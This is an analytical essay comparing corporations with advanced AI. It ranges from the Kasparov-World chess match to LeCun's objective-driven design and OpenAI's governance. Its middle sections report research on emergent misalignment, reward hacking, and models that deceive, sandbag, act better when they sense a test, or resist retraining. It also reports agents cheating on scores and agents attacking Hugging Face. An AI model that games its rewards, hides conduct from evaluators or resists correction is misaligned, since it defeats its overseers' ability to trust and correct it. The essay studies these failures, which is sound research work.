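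Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the whole game, but few of them did any serious analysis. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, report that about 5,000 people usually voted, and that 90% to 95% of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars became respected analysts.

Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the two groups. She collected the board's best ideas, checked them with grandmasters and published a tree of possible moves and replies, so that people didn't waste time on lines that others had already refuted. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that no one was known to have played in that position, which she had found while studying. The World Team narrowly adopted it, then followed her advice on every move until move 50. In *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush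 and Regan, 1999), she wrote that her name was in some respects "a pseudonym for the World Team Bulletin Boards".

The game was still a theoretical draw when the World Team erred on move 54. Krush recommended advancing a pawn, while the other three coaches preferred queen moves. The voters chose the pawn move, but computer analysis later showed that it lost and that either of the queen moves would have held the draw. Four moves later, an email from Krush arrived late and the team played a move that participants on the bulletin board knew would lose quickly. Some voters also cheated by voting many times. On 22 October, after four months and 62 moves, 51% voted to resign.

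Arbital takes Kasparov's victory as a sign that a large group plays little better than its best member. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. None of the World Team's members was as strong as Kasparov, yet together they made him work harder, he said, than he had in any other game, even though he could read their public discussions. Nielsen credits Krush's coordination, and points out that an earlier crowd without such coordination lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

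A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought the crowd had contributed little. In his view, a few experts did the work, and the voters helped mainly by following them. Having a day per move also reduced Kasparov's usual advantage, because everyone could consult books and try out moves on a board. The commenter would have bet on three weaker grandmasters working together to beat Kasparov at that pace. This view supports Nielsen's point about the value of collaboration but suggests that three people may be enough to get most of that value.

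Later crowds have had mixed results. According to Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, one crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen in 2002, when he was 11, but he beat another in 2014, and the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024. In 2025, 143,000 people drew with Carlsen, by then the world's top-ranked player, in a game that Michigan Public says took six and a half weeks. They had five coaches and nearly lost early on. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, reports that 35% voted for a fifth move that would have given away a piece, 700 votes fewer than the move that was chosen. A well-organised crowd can evidently play at about the level of a champion, but none of these crowds played far above it.

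### Work that people can divide

By contrast, Arbital says that Boeing's best aircraft would be far superior to anything one of its engineers could design alone. No engineer has time to learn everything about engines, wings, electronics and metal fatigue, but a company can give each subject to a specialist. The company's knowledge is therefore much broader than any individual's, though it may know no more about wings than its best wing designer does.

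Dividing the work also saves time, up to a limit. Suppose an airliner takes 20,000 years of work that people can share, plus two years of work that has to happen in sequence, such as testing a wing and then correcting it. One engineer would need 20,002 years, 1,000 would need 22, and 10,000 would need four, but even a million could not finish in less than two.

Coming up with a good strategy is much harder to divide among people. A group can ask every member for an idea and use the best one, but each extra member soon adds less. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100, and about two-thirds of ideas fall between 90 and 110.

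| Number of people asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

The first hundred people add 25 points, and the next 900 add only seven. These figures also assume that people think independently. If three-quarters of the variation in quality comes from things they share, such as textbooks, the improvement from asking a thousand people falls from 32 points to 16.

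An organisation can employ people who are wiser than its leaders without acting any more wisely, because whoever makes the decisions also has to recognise the best idea. On move 54, three of the World Team's four coaches had a move that would have saved the game, but the voters trusted the fourth. China's government had an accurate warning of famine in 1959, but the few men who made the decisions rejected it.

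Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like the board game Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often less shrewd than their cleverest employee. One sign is how often a company's share price drops after it does something foolish. Companies could make better forecasts with internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will be ready on time. Very few companies use them, and Arbital suggests this may be because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

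However, companies can do great harm without brilliant strategy. A drug company can send sales representatives to thousands of doctors at once, and an industry can lobby every member of a legislature. Such work can be divided among many people almost as easily as aircraft design. The oil companies in Russell's example had enough money and staff to repeat an ordinary message for decades, so they did not need a plan that no human could have conceived. "Outwitted" is therefore probably the wrong word for what they did to the rest of humanity, even if Russell is right about the result.

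### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways of being superintelligent in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes his example of a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equals about four and a half years of thinking without sleep.

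A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance is far above that of any existing system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, explains that it is especially good at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel, and that adding minds or organising them better can improve it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are.

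Companies come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, so companies lack superhuman speed. They also lack superhuman quality. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. That claim is untested, and Einstein needed a friend's help with the geometry, but the example fits the table above, in which adding people improves ideas only slowly.

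No present company can be a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, such a system must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, and companies are among the current systems. LeCun's term "super-human" is looser and requires only that a company can do more than one person can. He is right in that sense, which is enough to support his point that laws have long had to deal with entities more capable than the individuals who write them. But it doesn't show that laws could cope with an entity that is also superhuman in speed and quality.

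Companies can also acquire abilities that their employees lack by building machines. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could have hired an excellent player, but it probably couldn't have beaten the world champion. Six years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. A commentator took one of its decisive moves for a mistake, and a committee of human experts would probably have rejected the move.

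### Six differences between companies and advanced AI

Arbital's list of differences compares companies with a hypothetical future superintelligence that maximises paperclips. AI systems in 2026 already have some of the superintelligence's listed features.

The clearest difference is speed. A company cannot react faster than the people who approve its decisions, and it is usually much slower, which gives governments time to act. A language model can read a long contract and draft a reply in under a minute. In the airliner example, a team that thought ten times faster could cut two years of sequential work to about ten weeks, except for steps such as wing tests, which would take as long as before. Current AI systems also have to wait for factories, laboratories and human approval.

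Another difference is that an AI developer with enough computer chips can already run thousands of copies of a trained model at once. A company that wants a second expert has to find, hire and train one, which can take years. The copies add a lot of labour but less variety than the same number of people would, because they tend to share blind spots. A developer can also build a larger model, but a company can't increase the size of its employees' brains.

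Organisations have a limited ability to improve themselves. Companies improve their methods and tools all the time, and Krush's tree of moves made the World Team stronger during the game. But they can't redesign the brains of the people in them, and according to Arbital, their attempts at reform often produce more bureaucracy. Developers can change an AI system's basic workings, and they already use AI models to write code for developing the next ones. The danger Arbital describes is a system that does this by itself and improves further with each round. It is still uncertain whether such a process would speed up or run out of easy improvements.

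People inside a company coordinate badly because they have to explain things to each other in words and often want different things. Copies of a paperclip maximiser would all want the same thing, paperclips. Today's AI agents communicate largely in words, so they can misunderstand one another much as employees do. But the agents can still work together on a large scale, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

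AI systems still face rivals of similar strength, as large companies do, because several developers have models of similar ability. Arbital warns that AI systems that do research much faster than people could turn a developer's small lead into a decisive one. If they worked 100 times faster, a developer two months ahead would complete about 17 years' worth of human research before its nearest rival reached the point where it had started. That figure is too high if the research depends on experiments and new chips, which take time however fast the AI systems think.

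Finally, a company's members have lives of their own to protect. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would go to prison and receive only a small share of the gain. A board of directors is even less likely to approve a plan that would kill its own members. An AI system has no family or career, and present models refuse harmful requests mainly because their developers trained them to. Their refusals may be more reliable than an employee's, since nobody can threaten a model with dismissal, but they depend on the training having worked.

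### Two arguments from companies to AI

The argument that humanity will survive powerful AI because it has survived powerful companies works only if the things that made companies survivable also apply to AI. Companies are slow, face strong rivals and depend on people who don't want to die. If none of this were true of an AI system, we could learn little about its danger from the record of companies.

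Arbital calls the general mistake the noncentral fallacy, which means putting something in a familiar category and then assuming it behaves like the category's typical members. It also warns against "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits it. For example, an optimist compares AI to companies and a pessimist compares it to an intelligent species that displaces a weaker one, without either of them examining an AI system.

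The list of differences doesn't prove that AI will be catastrophic either. Anyone who relies on the list has to show that future systems will have these features and that the features matter for the harm in question. Some differences also favour AI, such as being able to test a copy first.

The opposite argument is that companies show AI will be misaligned. A large company is more capable than any of its members, most of whom want to treat others well, yet it may cheat customers or hide the dangers of its products. This should trouble anyone who expects a very intelligent machine to be kind simply because it is intelligent. Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence* include a similar warning from Bostrom, that a powerful intelligent system need not be good or reliably wise.

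But a company's misconduct may come from human self-interest, such as Wells Fargo employees' fear of being fired. A machine with no job to lose would not cheat for that reason. If self-interest were the only cause of corporate misconduct, the argument would fail.

Facebook's news feed suggests that a bad proxy can cause harm even when the system pursuing it has no self-interest. The ranking program gave extra prominence to posts with angry reactions because its formula scored them higher. People's self-interest explains why Facebook was slow to change the formula, but not why the program followed it. Self-interest often makes such harm worse and slower to correct.

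Companies are therefore good evidence that a capable system can pursue something other than what people want, but they provide little evidence of how likely a particular AI system is to do so, because that depends on what it learned in training.

### Companies staffed by AI agents

Companies also use AI, although the comparison so far has treated the two as separate. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents would gain their speed and their ability to be copied. It would also keep its bank accounts, contracts, lobbyists and legal rights, which an AI system does not have by itself. Such a company could be closer to Arbital's paperclip maximiser than an ordinary company or a chatbot is.

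This reply is a reason to be less confident that companies will stay as manageable as they have been. It also makes LeCun's and Russell's comparison more useful, because a government would have to regulate the company and align its agents at the same time. Some differences between companies and AI would remain, because human owners and directors could still go to prison and the company would still have competitors, although they might also be using AI agents.

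Replacing staff with copies would also change how mistakes pass through an organisation. Suppose ten employees review a harmful plan, each with an independent 10% chance of approving it. The chance that all ten approve is one in ten billion. If ten copies of a model have the same blind spot, the chance that they all approve could be close to 10%. Real employees' decisions are not independent either, as the cheating at Wells Fargo showed. A company could reduce the problem by using models from different developers, as long as the models had not all learned the same mistake.

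Even agents that behave well individually could do harm as a group. Suppose an insurance company has one agent write accurate advertisements that emphasise a policy's benefits, a second find the people most likely to buy it, and a third design a cancellation process that keeps refunds low. Each does its job without lying or breaking the law. But if the most likely buyers are confused elderly people who don't need the policy, the three agents have together created a system that exploits them financially.

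A human employee might hear from an upset customer and work out what was happening, though many employees in that position have kept quiet. A developer that tested each agent separately would probably find nothing wrong. To discover the harm, it would have to test all three agents together and check what happened to the customers.

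## Changing the goals of a trained AI model

A developer that finds a fault in its AI agents can retrain every copy, which no employer can do to its staff. LeCun's optimism in 2019 rested on this advantage. Facebook's engineers could edit the formula that ranked the news feed, but the large language models behind today's AI agents contain no such formula. Developers can influence a model's behavior in several ways, but they cannot directly edit the goal it ends up pursuing.

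### What developers can change

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word in existing texts. In later training, often called fine-tuning, they show it examples of good answers, or they give each answer it writes a score, called the reward, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model is in use, developers can also give it written instructions, which it processes together with each request.

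A developer can easily change the reward, but models with different tendencies can earn the same reward. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing tests on 1,000 programming tasks, and 50 of the tests have a flaw that lets a worthless program pass. A model that always tries to solve the task, and succeeds 90% of the time, scores 900. A model that does equally well on the sound tests but exploits every flawed one scores 855 + 50 = 905, so training favours it. If the developer repairs the 50 tests, both models score 900. The corrected reward no longer distinguishes between them, so the tendency to exploit flaws can survive until the model encounters another flawed test.

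The weights determine how the model behaves, and a developer can change any of them. But none of them is labelled as the goal, and the weights that affect the model's goals also affect its grammar, knowledge and politeness. An adjustment meant to change one habit can therefore change others.

Written instructions work only as well as earlier training allows. This is why LeCun, in an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), called the prompt "a very weak specification" of a language model's objective. The shutdown tests support his view, since the same instruction worked on OpenAI's models and mostly failed on Grok 4.

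### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small change in training can affect a model's behavior well beyond the task it was trained on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security weakness. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

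According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was just as bad, so bad code alone can't explain the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses one explanation, which is that the examples serve as evidence during training about who wrote them. Someone who slips a weakness into another person's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing the same code for a security course doesn't suggest this.

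Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so this model's misalignment can't have come from the style of example answers.

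Wang and colleagues also found evidence in LeCun's favor. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. Ordinary human-written data rarely caused misalignment unless the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had made it slightly incoherent. The danger is therefore smaller than Betley's result may suggest, provided that somebody notices the misalignment.

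### Learning to exploit the tests

Developers would not usually train a model on sabotaged code, but they often use imperfect rewards. A model is *reward hacking* when it earns a reward without doing the intended task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit the tests in programming tasks also became misaligned in other situations. Some pretended to share their developers' aims or undermined safety research.

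The most reliable remedy they tested was telling the models during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The models still exploited them, but the misalignment mostly did not spread. This fits the explanation of Betley's result, because cheating implies much less about the cheater when it is permitted.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model had to exploit a weakness to pass. By the end of training, the models that learned to do this did it almost every time. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Models that learned to exploit the tests scored 0.25 to 0.36, while those that received the permissive instruction scored about the same as models that never learned to exploit them.

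Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model this permission in advance. Before the programming tasks, they trained Llama on about 56,000 documents, written by other AI systems, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. Judged by its answers, the model had accepted the idea. It described reward hacking favorably, defended it in debates and approved of its own exploits. Yet after the programming tasks it was more misaligned than the models not trained on these documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

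The experiment included only four training runs with the documents and five without, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, and only one of them picks the four highest-scoring runs. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have had a 1 in 126 chance, or 0.8%, of getting the four highest scores.

Jose and Stastny could use documents to create a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical opinion, and later training spread that opinion as they had predicted. The documents failed to override an association the model already had, but a developer who relied on the model's own statements would have thought the treatment had worked.

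In a less alarming result, Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. A 2026 replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the permissive instruction in the models they tested, so the instruction is less dependable than Anthropic's study suggested. Reward hacking can clearly worsen a model's behavior on other tasks, but nobody can yet predict by how much.

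### Editing a model from the inside

LeCun's idea of direct modification suggests something more precise than retraining, such as finding the part of the network that causes bad conduct and switching it off. Researchers can do a version of this. Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable ideas. They then compared the activity before and after harmful fine-tuning to find which features had grown stronger. Strengthening one especially influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better.

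*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four other models. Adjusting a single feature could raise a well-behaved model's rate of misaligned answers to up to 62%, or bring a misaligned model's rate close to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

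These methods are the closest thing to the control LeCun described, but they have two important limits. First, Wang and colleagues knew what to look for because they had caused the misalignment and had an unharmed copy for comparison. A developer who suspects an unknown fault may have neither advantage. Second, the adjustment has to stay in place while the model runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that editing the weights after the harmful training did not remove the disposition, although blocking the relevant activity during training prevented it.

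### Training against deception

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes the experiment. The researchers taught the models to reason about written rules against covert actions, then measured how often the models took such actions in 26 kinds of test, most of them unlike the training. The rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

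However, the models often reasoned that they were probably being tested, and the training made them say so more explicitly. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, removing remarks about being tested made covert actions more frequent, and adding such remarks made them rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models behaving well when they detected a test.

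A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 95% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of about 0.35%. If it mistakes only 10% of its ordinary work for a test, the rate in ordinary work will be about 4.5%, or 13 times as high. The training might still have helped a good deal, because the untrained model could have behaved worse outside the tests.

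The same researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical successor, then tried to remove that goal with the new training. The sabotage stopped, but certain prompts brought it back. In another experiment, they gave a model the safety training and then trained it further for performance alone, and its deceptive actions increased again. Later training may therefore undo a correction, which matters because commercial developers keep training their models.

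Researchers cannot rely on a model's remarks to tell whether it has detected a test, because models may detect one without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six models that separated test questions from ordinary users' requests. Given one of each, the best version of this measure told them apart more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had noticed a test, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did give a sign. Some of the measure's accuracy may come from differences in style, since test questions are often tidier than what people type into a chatbot. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment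 because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests, however large, can distinguish a model that has the intended objective from one that pursues it only when something suggests a test. Employers have the same difficulty with staff who work hard only when watched. A manager can visit unannounced or ask customers, and AI developers can similarly check records of real use.

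### Automating the corrections

The best recent evidence for LeCun's view is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI systems worked on correcting ten known faults, including deception, flattery, social bias and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the relevant research, proposed training methods, tried them on a smaller model and shared their results. Each attempt could use one processor for about half an hour. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers or see the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

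Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five tests. The score was the geometric mean of these results, so an agent could not do well by fixing only the easiest test. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the three results. A method that closes 20% of the gap on each test gets a score of 20%.

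For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had not known about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the fault in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because only they could revise their ideas after seeing the results.

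These improvements were partial. In some runs aimed at reducing flattery, for example, the agents closed less than a third of the gap. But in a separate trial, another Claude model had only 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Using about 2,400 training examples, it raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

The agents also had a target, and Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score through random variation. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt, but they warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

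The method also works only on faults that people already know how to measure, a limit that Chen and colleagues accept. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026) argues that much alignment research lacks reliable tests, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their corrections survive extensive later training on other tasks, which weakened the effects of the anti-deception training.

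### LeCun's objective-driven machines

LeCun considers language models the wrong design, so he does not have to defend them. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that can. He wants these systems to plan by searching for actions that achieve an objective within fixed limits he calls guardrails. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches how such a system would choose its actions.

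1. A perception module uses sensors to estimate the current state of the world.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the state that each action would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states. Its built-in part, the intrinsic cost, is a single number for how bad a state is. A trainable part, the critic, estimates how much intrinsic cost will follow later.
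5. The planner compares many sequences, chooses the one with the lowest total cost, and the machine acts.

Suppose a robot has to bring coffee across a room and a woman is standing in the way. Its designers penalize it one point per second, plus 1,000 points multiplied by the predicted chance of hurting her.

| Plan | Time | Predicted chance of injury | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past her | 20 seconds | 10% | 20 + 100 = 120 |
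| Squeeze around her | 35 seconds | 0.1% | 35 + 1 = 36 |
| Wait until she moves | 60 seconds | 0% | 60 |

The robot squeezes around her. If the designers add a guardrail that forbids any plan with a predicted risk above 0.05%, the robot has to wait. This is what LeCun means when he says such machines will be safe "by construction". The robot can't ignore the guardrail the way a language model might ignore an instruction, because it never considers a plan that breaks the guardrail. Engineers would also know where the objective is and could read it, which would remove much of the difficulty they have with language models.

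The design still depends on the numbers its designers choose and on the quality of its predictions. If they multiplied the risk by 100 instead of 1,000 and added no guardrail, pushing past the woman would subtract only 30 points, and the robot would do it. If the world model left out the pan of hot oil she was holding, the robot might burn her even though the predicted risk was within its guardrail.

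LeCun acknowledged in the 2025 interview that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible. He expected progress to be gradual, starting with machines about as intelligent as a rat or a cat, which would give engineers time to make them safe. He thought an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as one's next flight is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate aviation far more strictly than AI. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems already need approval, and that chatbots pose too little risk to need it. He also said, a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that language models had not caused much harm.

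### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's paper leaves out the most important part of the design. He points out that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module to make a capable machine kind or controllable.

In his paper, LeCun suggests that the module could include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes thinks each would give the machine a reason to escape human control. A machine that dislikes a low battery, for example, would want to make sure nobody could refuse to charge it. Designers could leave out hunger, but Byrnes doubts that a machine could learn well without curiosity. Useful goals, such as inventing a better solar cell, also create a similar incentive to escape control.

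The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes imagines that engineers might build these by having people rate video clips for signs of joy, pain and praise, training a network to predict the ratings, and putting that network in the cost module. The machine would then get an excellent score for keeping people permanently drugged and grateful. The ratings are a proxy for people's welfare that becomes less reliable in situations unlike the original clips. The critic may also misjudge unfamiliar plans, because it has learned only from past experience.

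A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for plans with low estimated costs, whether or not the estimates are right. Suppose the cost module badly underestimates the harm of one plan in a million. A machine that considers ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting such a plan. One that considers ten million will almost certainly find at least one, and will choose it because it looks better than all the plans whose harm was estimated accurately. More intelligence would therefore increase the risk from the same flaw.

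One reader of Byrnes's essay reasonably objected that the cost module would probably receive the world model's summary of a situation rather than raw video, so strange images would be less likely to fool it. Byrnes agreed that this could help, but replied that people would then have to rate summaries they might not understand, and that the summaries would change as the machine learned. He also agrees that a solution probably exists, since human brains produce kindness somehow, but he does not think it is safe to develop the rest of the machine first.

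LeCun's plan to start with simple machines partly addresses his concern, because engineers could correct a robot cat's cost function before they built anything smarter. The plan is less reassuring about flaws that appear only in machines that can search through plans beyond a cat's understanding.

LeCun's paper is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 argument. It says the intrinsic cost module must be immutable, closed to learning and outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. That would stop the machine from rewriting its own objective. But if it also stopped engineers from changing a machine in use, they would lose the easy correction that LeCun had promised. As a compromise, one of Byrnes's readers proposed keeping the module fixed in each version and having people revise it slowly between versions. People could then correct the next version, but would have to recall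 faulty machines already in use.

### Whether AI should have goals at all

Bengio would avoid the problem of choosing goals by building AI without any. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, he proposed systems that make predictions as an idealised scientist would, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. LeCun objected in a post reproduced in the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason, that they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training texts.

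LeCun's explanation has some support. Vetter and colleagues found villains in web documents, which suggests that models do absorb bad characters from human writing. But imitation isn't the whole problem, because developers now also train language models with rewards, and Anthropic's study traced misalignment to that training.

His claim that nothing is useful without an objective is too strong. A weather model has a training objective, to reduce forecast error, but it does not try to change the weather, and its forecasts are still useful. Bengio's predictor could estimate how many deaths each of ten flood defences would prevent. A government would still need a goal to choose one, so an institution would again face the problem of goals. And a company that wanted an agent rather than an adviser could connect the predictor to a program that carries out whichever plan scores best on profit.

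### Readable charters and retrainable models

Companies and AI models are difficult to correct for nearly opposite reasons. People can read a company's charter, bonus scheme and sales targets, and employees can explain how these work in practice. At Wells Fargo, the hard part was getting executives to act on what staff told them. A developer can retrain a model without its consent, but may not know what needs correcting, because the reward, the instructions and the model's statements can all look right while its behaviour is wrong.

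There are exceptions to both sides of this contrast. A charter can also mislead, as Wells Fargo's assurances to investors did, and some models may come to resist retraining. Jose and Stastny cite experiments in which models protected their existing goals or deliberately underperformed to avoid modification. This resistance has so far appeared mainly in tests, but it would mean that AI shares the institutions' difficulty as well as having its own.

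Once people know of a harm, they can usually correct a model much faster than they can correct a company. Chen and colleagues' agents took hours or days to correct faults that people had already described and measured. An unknown fault can last much longer, and copies of the model will repeat it in every conversation until someone notices. Outsiders may notice first, as customers and journalists often do with companies, but only the people who control the weights can retrain the model.

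## How OpenAI governed itself and its AI agents

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to make sure that the people who control the models' weights would put the public before profit. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's record is therefore relevant both to aligning a company with the public and to aligning machines with the company that built them.

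### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose mission was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2019, its leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so they set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss, explains that most of the nonprofit's directors held no stake in the company and that all of them had a duty to pursue the mission. Microsoft, which committed more than $13 billion, had no vote on the board, though for a time it could send an observer.

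OpenAI also capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. For example, if one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The cap was meant to give investors less reason to push for profit at the expense of safety. Weiss doubts that it could. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to the technology or to sell them computing power, and a cap on profits doesn't affect those benefits. He also argues that a cap can make investors less willing to wait for a safer product.

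Suppose an investor's earnings are capped at $100 million, and releasing a product now would earn her that much. If the company spends another year on safety, her stake is equally likely to earn $300 million or $20 million. Without a cap, she would prefer to wait, because the average is $160 million. With the cap, the $300 million becomes $100 million and the average falls to $60 million, so she will press for an early release. Few investors would ever reach a cap of 100 times their investment, which weakens both the intended effect and this side effect.

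### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the employees signed a letter threatening to quit, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team, and investors considered writing off their stakes. Five days later, the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had wanted him removed lost their seats.

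Russell remarked in 2019 that the public couldn't switch Facebook off because a profit-seeking company stood in the way. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to overrule the company's management, but they had to reverse a dismissal within a week. Weiss uses the episode to distinguish formal control, such as votes and board seats, from the informal control held by people a company can't do without.

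It is less clear that financial interests overrode safety concerns. The board accused Altman of a lack of candour rather than a particular dangerous decision, and many employees may have thought the directors had made a mistake. Employees also had a financial stake in the company, so their letter could have reflected loyalty, self-interest or both.

Weiss uses a simple model to show that even directors who care only about society may give in to pressure. A startup is about to finish its first product, and a safety feature would make the product worth 10 points more to society. Its investor threatens to withdraw all funding unless the startup releases the product immediately. If the directors refuse, the startup closes and society gets nothing.

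| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Directors' choice without the threat | Directors' choice under the threat | Cost of the threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Do not release | Do not release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release | Let the startup close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release | Release without the feature | 10 |

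In the last row, the directors are right to give in, because a product worth 5 is better than none. Directors who refused any avoidable risk could resist the threat, but they would deprive society of useful products.

Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff, which for the directors was in one way a worse threat than closure. If those employees could release the harmful product in the second row from their new jobs, the directors' refusal would move the work to a company with no nonprofit board without preventing the harm.

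### Who controls OpenAI since 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company in exchange for shares. Weiss cites a report that investors had made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on a new structure without the profit cap. AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. OpenAI revised it in May 2025 and completed the restructuring that October.

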